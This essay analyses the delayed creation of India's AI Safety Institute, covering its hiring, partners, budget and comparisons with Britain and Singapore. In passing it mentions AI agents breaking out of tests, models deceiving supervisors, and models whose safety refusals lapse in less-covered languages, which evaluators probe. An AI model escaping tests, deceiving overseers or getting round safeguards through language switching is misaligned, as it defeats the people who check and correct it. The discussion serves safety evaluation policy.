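Six weeks before the announcement, the opposition politician Derek O'Brien asked in the Rajya Sabha whether the institute would be an adviser or a regulator, and whether the government had decided how to choose the institute's members. The written reply, MeitY's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), answered neither question. It covered data labs and skills rankings at length, but its only information about the institute was that the government had held a consultation. The ministry probably had no plan yet, though it may have had one it didn't want to reveal.

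IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025), which appeared the day after the announcement, was in the future tense. The mission would "incubate" the institute, and partners would join it later. In February 2026 a document from PIB, the government's press office, named it among the new institutions India was establishing. Three months later the ministry was looking for someone to run it, in Digital India Corporation's *Director* (2026). Digital India Corporation is the ministry's company, and IndiaAI is one of its divisions. Put in order, the official accounts go back and forth:

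| Date | Source | Status of the institute |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | IndiaAI | Announced, to be set up |
| May 2025 | IndiaAI's call for partners | Established |
| February 2026 | PIB | Being established |
| March 2026 | New India Samachar | At work |
| May 2026 | Digital India Corporation | Seeking a director, who will finalise its scope of work |
| October 2026 | Ayush, on Shrivastava's remarks | Formal constitution still to come |
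| November 2026 | NDTV, citing officials | Under consideration |

The simplest way to reconcile these is that the government has named an institute and attached existing projects to it, but has not created a body with members, staff and terms of reference. Indian ministries usually "constitute" such a body by issuing an order that sets these out. The officials who spoke to NDTV may have meant something stronger, such as an institute with a basis in the planned AI law. The government has not said publicly which legal form it prefers.

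An American company that agreed to let Indian testers see an unreleased model would want a contract covering confidentiality and liability. Until the institute is a legal entity, the ministry or Digital India Corporation would presumably have to sign on its behalf.

### Partners, a director and one assistant manager

According to fundsforNGOs, a website that tracks grants, the May 2025 call for partners listed seven areas of work: safety research, legal and ethical frameworks, data standards, capacity building, product development, testing and evaluation, and AI metrology (the science of measuring what AI systems do). The last two are about testing, and neither excludes frontier models. Organisations could apply jointly, and the division of work among partners was to depend partly on the institute's own work plan.

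One eligibility rule limits the expertise available to the institute. Partners had to be at least 51% owned by Indian citizens or people of Indian origin, and could not be subsidiaries of foreign corporations. The rule makes sense for a body that might one day test foreign companies' products, but it excludes the Indian research arms of Google and Microsoft, whose staff are among the people in India most familiar with large models. Individual researchers could leave those companies to join an IIT, though probably for less money.

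IndiaAI does not seem to have published a list of chosen partners. Almost sixteen months after the deadline, Rudra Chaudhuri wrote in Hindustan Times only that the institute had drawn a range of proposals. The partners may also have been waiting for the work plan, because finalising the institute's scope had by then become the director's job, and no director had been appointed.

The director's job, as advertised in May 2026, is a contract post in New Delhi, with applications due by 2 June. The director will recruit researchers, engineers and policy specialists, manage the partners, represent the institute abroad, and advise senior officials on emerging risks. Two other duties bear directly on the gap. The director will oversee evaluation and red-teaming of AI systems "developed and deployed in India", though it isn't clear whether that includes a model built in California and used in Chennai.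 The director will also help bring safety into the mission's other pillars, including models and computing, which would supply the link between safety and model building that the Cabinet left out in 2024. Digital India Corporation did not mention dangerous capabilities in the duties, though a director could easily fit them under "risk assessment".

No appointment had become public by early December 2026, six months after the deadline. In October, Chaudhuri urged the government not to wait for "a hiring cycle".

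The IndiaAI Mission, which oversees the institute, also had no chief executive when it began looking for a safety director. *Abhishek Singh of IndiaAI Mission named director general of National Testing Agency* (2026) reports that an order of 31 March moved Singh, then chief executive, to the body that runs India's big entrance exams, with no successor named. The post stayed empty until 2 June, the day applications for the safety director's job closed. According to IndianMandarins' *UIDAI CEO gets additional charge of CEO AI Mission* (2026), the government then gave it to Saurabh Vijay on top of his job running the authority behind the Aadhaar identity numbers. Asianet Newsable's *IndiaAI Mission appoints Saurabh Vijay as CEO, Sudeep as COO* (2026) reports that Shrivastava took over as chief operating officer the same week. The new safety director will therefore report to a part-time chief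 executive.

The mission's earlier hiring for the safety pillar was modest. In January, Digital India Corporation (2026) advertised for one assistant manager to assess proposals, track milestones and prepare dashboards. Candidates needed two years of experience in technology policy and two in project management, but did not need to know how to test a model. These requirements were reasonable because the pillar was a grants programme.

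The same company knows how to recruit technical staff when it wants them. In *AI Safety Researcher*, Digital India Corporation sought someone to evaluate government AI systems for bias, hallucination and safety, and to find how attackers could exploit them through prompts, data or connected tools. The role supports the National e-Governance Division and has no stated connection with the safety institute. The work is defensive and concerns the government's own products, but someone who can do it could learn to test an AI agent from Anthropic fairly quickly.

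### Committees in five months

The government moved much faster on committees than on the institute. In November 2025 the governance guidelines recommended a coordinating group, an expert committee and a working safety institute. By April 2026 MeitY had set up the AI Governance and Economic Group and the Technology and Policy Expert Committee (Mint, 2026). The institute, announced more than a year before either body, still had no director.

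One explanation is that committees are easier to set up than an institute. Their members already have jobs, and a ministry can create one by issuing an order. An institute needs salaries, premises, computers and someone willing to leave a good post for a temporary contract. If so, the contrast is evidence of weak capacity. But it also suggests where officials put their effort, since they could have appointed an interim director from an IIT, with a few seconded staff, just as quickly.

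Other countries show the same pattern. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), an assessment led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, used public information up to the end of August 2026 to compare 24 countries' readiness for frontier risks. It found most of them relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical evaluation and in checking compliance. Many governments evidently find it easier to set up a body than to give it the ability to test AI systems. Fewer than 30% of the countries, so at most seven, had relatively stable arrangements for sharing reports of incidents and near misses.

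### Britain and Singapore

Britain moved much faster. In April 2023 the government announced the taskforce that became its institute, with £100 million (then roughly Rs 1,000 crore), about 50 times the budget of India's safety pillar. Within two months it named a chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth. By 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff. It released its testing software, Inspect, in 2024, free for anyone to use, so an Indian team would not have to write such software from scratch.

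Britain is a rich country that hosts Google DeepMind, so Singapore, which has no frontier developer of its own, is a fairer comparison for India. In 2024 Singapore's government gave the role of safety institute to the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University. The centre had started in 2022 with S$50 million, about Rs 300 crore. It also researches privacy technology and other aspects of trust, so only part of the money goes on testing models. Even so, the centre began with nearly 15 times what India allotted to safety, and Singapore has fewer people than Hyderabad.

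The ratios exaggerate the difference in what each institute could do, because salaries in India are lower and the partners in a hub-and-spoke network bring their own laboratories. A more instructive difference is that Singapore gave the job to a university centre that already had a director, researchers and money, while India announced an institute first and has spent nearly two years assembling one. India could still designate an existing centre as the hub, and the October 2024 consultation discussed placing the institute in an academic setting. The people behind India's 13 projects would be natural recruits, but their experience is mostly with local harms.

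### The ASTRA database

*ASTRA*, a catalogue of AI risks in India, helps show how far that experience reaches. It was written by researchers at Ashoka University and the EkStep Foundation, a non-profit that supported the work. The safety institute neither produced nor funded it. According to Digital Watch's *Building Trustworthy AI Foundations and Practical Pathways* (2026), a summary of a panel in Delhi that February, the catalogue has 37 types of risk, and one of the researchers told the audience that these include AI systems that seek power. The catalogue therefore seems to connect local harms with frontier risk.

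*ASTRA* (Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues, 2026) is mostly about local harms. Its table of risks has about 35 entries, and roughly three-quarters are "social" risks such as caste bias, invented loan terms and lessons that fail when the power goes out. One entry covers dangerous capabilities, with the example of a model that gives non-experts step-by-step instructions for making harmful biological compounds. Power-seeking has no entry, though the table is only a snapshot of a larger database that may include it. The example in the panel summary is a trading system that makes huge losses on its own, a serious failure but not obviously an attempt to gain power.

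The team's method helps explain the balance. The team collected documented cases of harm or risk in India, selected those caused by a system's design, and grouped them into types, beginning with education and lending. It counted a risk as an AI safety risk if a new version of the AI could conceivably reduce it. A biased credit model qualifies because better training data could fix it, while an autonomous weapon doing what its makers intended does not. An agent that breaks out of its test would clearly qualify. But a catalogue of reported Indian cases will contain few dangers that have not yet happened in India. Aggarwal and colleagues acknowledge that AI failures are often rare surprises whose likelihood nobody can estimate, and they argue that severity must be assessed anyway.

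The vocabulary can also mislead. *ASTRA* uses "situational awareness" for problems with systems designed for fast internet and modern tablets but used where there are none. Frontier researchers use the same phrase for a model's knowledge that it is an AI and may be under test. *ASTRA*'s table lists a tutoring system that teaches last year's syllabus as "misalignment", and its "frontier risks" include a credit score that comes without an explanation. These labels are sensible for the paper's purposes, but a minister who saw them in a list might think that India already had people working on the risks that frontier researchers study.

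### What carries over to frontier testing

Testing for local harms and testing for frontier risks involve much of the same routine work. Someone who has tested a dozen models for caste bias knows how to run thousands of prompts repeatedly, grade the answers, measure how often the graders disagree, and notice when a badly worded question has spoiled the result. These skills would be just as useful for testing whether a model will help write malware.

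Bias tests and dangerous-capability evaluations differ mainly in the expertise they require and in what the testers are trying to find. A bias test records what a model does when asked a normal question. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, testers try to find the most the model can do, so they have to draw the ability out with tools, better instructions and sometimes extra training. If they give up too soon, they may report that a dangerous model is safe. In a hacking test, for example, only someone who knows how to break into a network can tell whether the model failed because it lacked the ability or because the tester gave it a poor tool.

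For biology, the testers may also need a controlled trial with people. Suppose 10% of novices can complete a harmless laboratory task that resembles a step in making a pathogen, and the question is whether a model raises that to 20%. The number of people needed in each group, with and without the model, is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two success rates. The 7.84 comes from the usual standard of an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. With 0.10 and 0.20 this gives 196, so the trial needs almost 400 novices, each supervised in a laboratory. A test of caste bias with 1,000 stories can run overnight on rented chips, which is partly why universities can do it without a national institute.

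Cyber and agent testing fall between the two, because a practice network is only software and India has many security engineers. The Anvil project and CERT-In's work with Mythos build relevant experience. An Indian institute could plausibly do useful work on agents within a year or so of hiring staff, whereas a biological programme would need specialist partners and take much longer.

### Testing in Telugu

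Of the skills used in local testing, knowledge of languages applies most directly to frontier testing. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply with the same request in a language its safety training barely covered, so testing a powerful model's safeguards requires people who speak those languages.

In 2025, members of the international network of safety institutes tested two open-weight models in ten languages, in a joint exercise led by Singapore. They used translated prompts on subjects such as privacy, crime and attempts to get round safeguards, and both human speakers and an AI model graded the answers. The languages included Telugu, which more than 80 million people in India speak, but not Hindi. India did not take part, though Kenya, Japan, South Korea, Britain and several others did.

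This counts against the idea that only a lack of money or advanced technology held India back, since Kenya has far less of both. Many Indian universities could do a good job of translating prompts into Telugu and grading the answers. More likely, India was held back by a failure of organisation, because it was outside the network when it formed and had no functioning institute to send. A government that cared a great deal about multilingual safety could have worked around this, for instance by asking IIT Hyderabad to take part on its behalf.

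India has since promoted multilingual evaluation to others. At the Delhi summit in February 2026, participants encouraged companies to join multilingual evaluation initiatives as one of several voluntary commitments, according to ISAS (2026), a research institute at the National University of Singapore. India has no body of its own to run or check such tests, so it depends on companies to join these initiatives.

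### Vatsa's claim about benchmarks

Indic-Bias, *ImplicitBBQ* and the other Indian bias tests contradict Mayank Vatsa's complaint about benchmarks if it is taken literally. As a senior AI researcher, Vatsa surely knows of work like this, so he probably meant something narrower.

Ayush reports that he also said none of the scientific models use benchmarks developed independently in India. This claim is harder to refute. *ImplicitBBQ*, for example, builds on an existing foreign set of questions, so it may not count as independent. More importantly, a set of questions fully becomes a benchmark when developers report their scores on it and customers compare them, but Sarvam's main published scores are for skills such as mathematics and coding.

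Vatsa's claim is better supported on frontier risk. None of the Indian benchmarks discussed here measures whether a model could carry out a cyberattack, help with a weapon or deceive its supervisors. But India could borrow other countries' tests for most of these abilities.

### What each explanation predicts

The clearest evidence on whether the gap was a choice is in the documents, where a government can mention frontier risk without the money and staff that testing requires. Officials left dangerous capabilities out of the project calls, the competition for model builders and the director's duties. They seem to have reused an idea of "responsible AI" that they had settled on in 2024, before the institute existed. It's unlikely that they considered frontier testing and rejected it, because there is no sign that anyone argued against it.

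Capacity explains more of what has happened since the summer of 2026, as officials have grown more worried about frontier AI. CERT-In, which has staff and a clear legal role, ran exercises and obtained access to Mythos. The institute, which has neither, did nothing comparable. If ministers had simply decided to leave frontier risk to others, CERT-In would not have acted either. Still, Vaishnaw was naming deepfakes as a major focus in The New Indian Express as late as October, and the government has not made a dangerous-capability test a condition of its support for Sarvam's new model, which it could do without the institute.

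The two explanations imply different behaviour once a director starts work. If the emphasis is a choice, a well-staffed institute's next round of projects will still be mostly about deepfakes, bias and Indian languages. The institute will use any access to Anthropic's models to check how well they behave in Hindi or Tamil, and leave work on dangerous capabilities to Britain or CERT-In. If the trouble is capacity, the director is likely to hire security engineers early. The institute is then likely to begin with agent and cyber tests, where Indian skills are closest to what is needed, and to ask for well over Rs 20.46 crore.

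The scope of work will probably be the earliest sign, since the director can write it before hiring anyone. If it includes dangerous-capability evaluations, even as a task for the second year, that would be strong evidence that officials want them and that organisational problems have delayed them. If it leaves them out after everything that happened in 2026, lack of capacity will be a much weaker explanation for the gap.

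The delay could also become the institute's policy without anyone deciding on it. IndiaAI plans to assign work by its partners' expertise, and most of its current researchers specialise in fairness, privacy and deepfakes. A director from the same universities will find those projects easier to judge and those researchers easier to hire. After two or three years the institute's staff and their interests would be settled, and a minister who then wanted frontier tests would have to build a second team.
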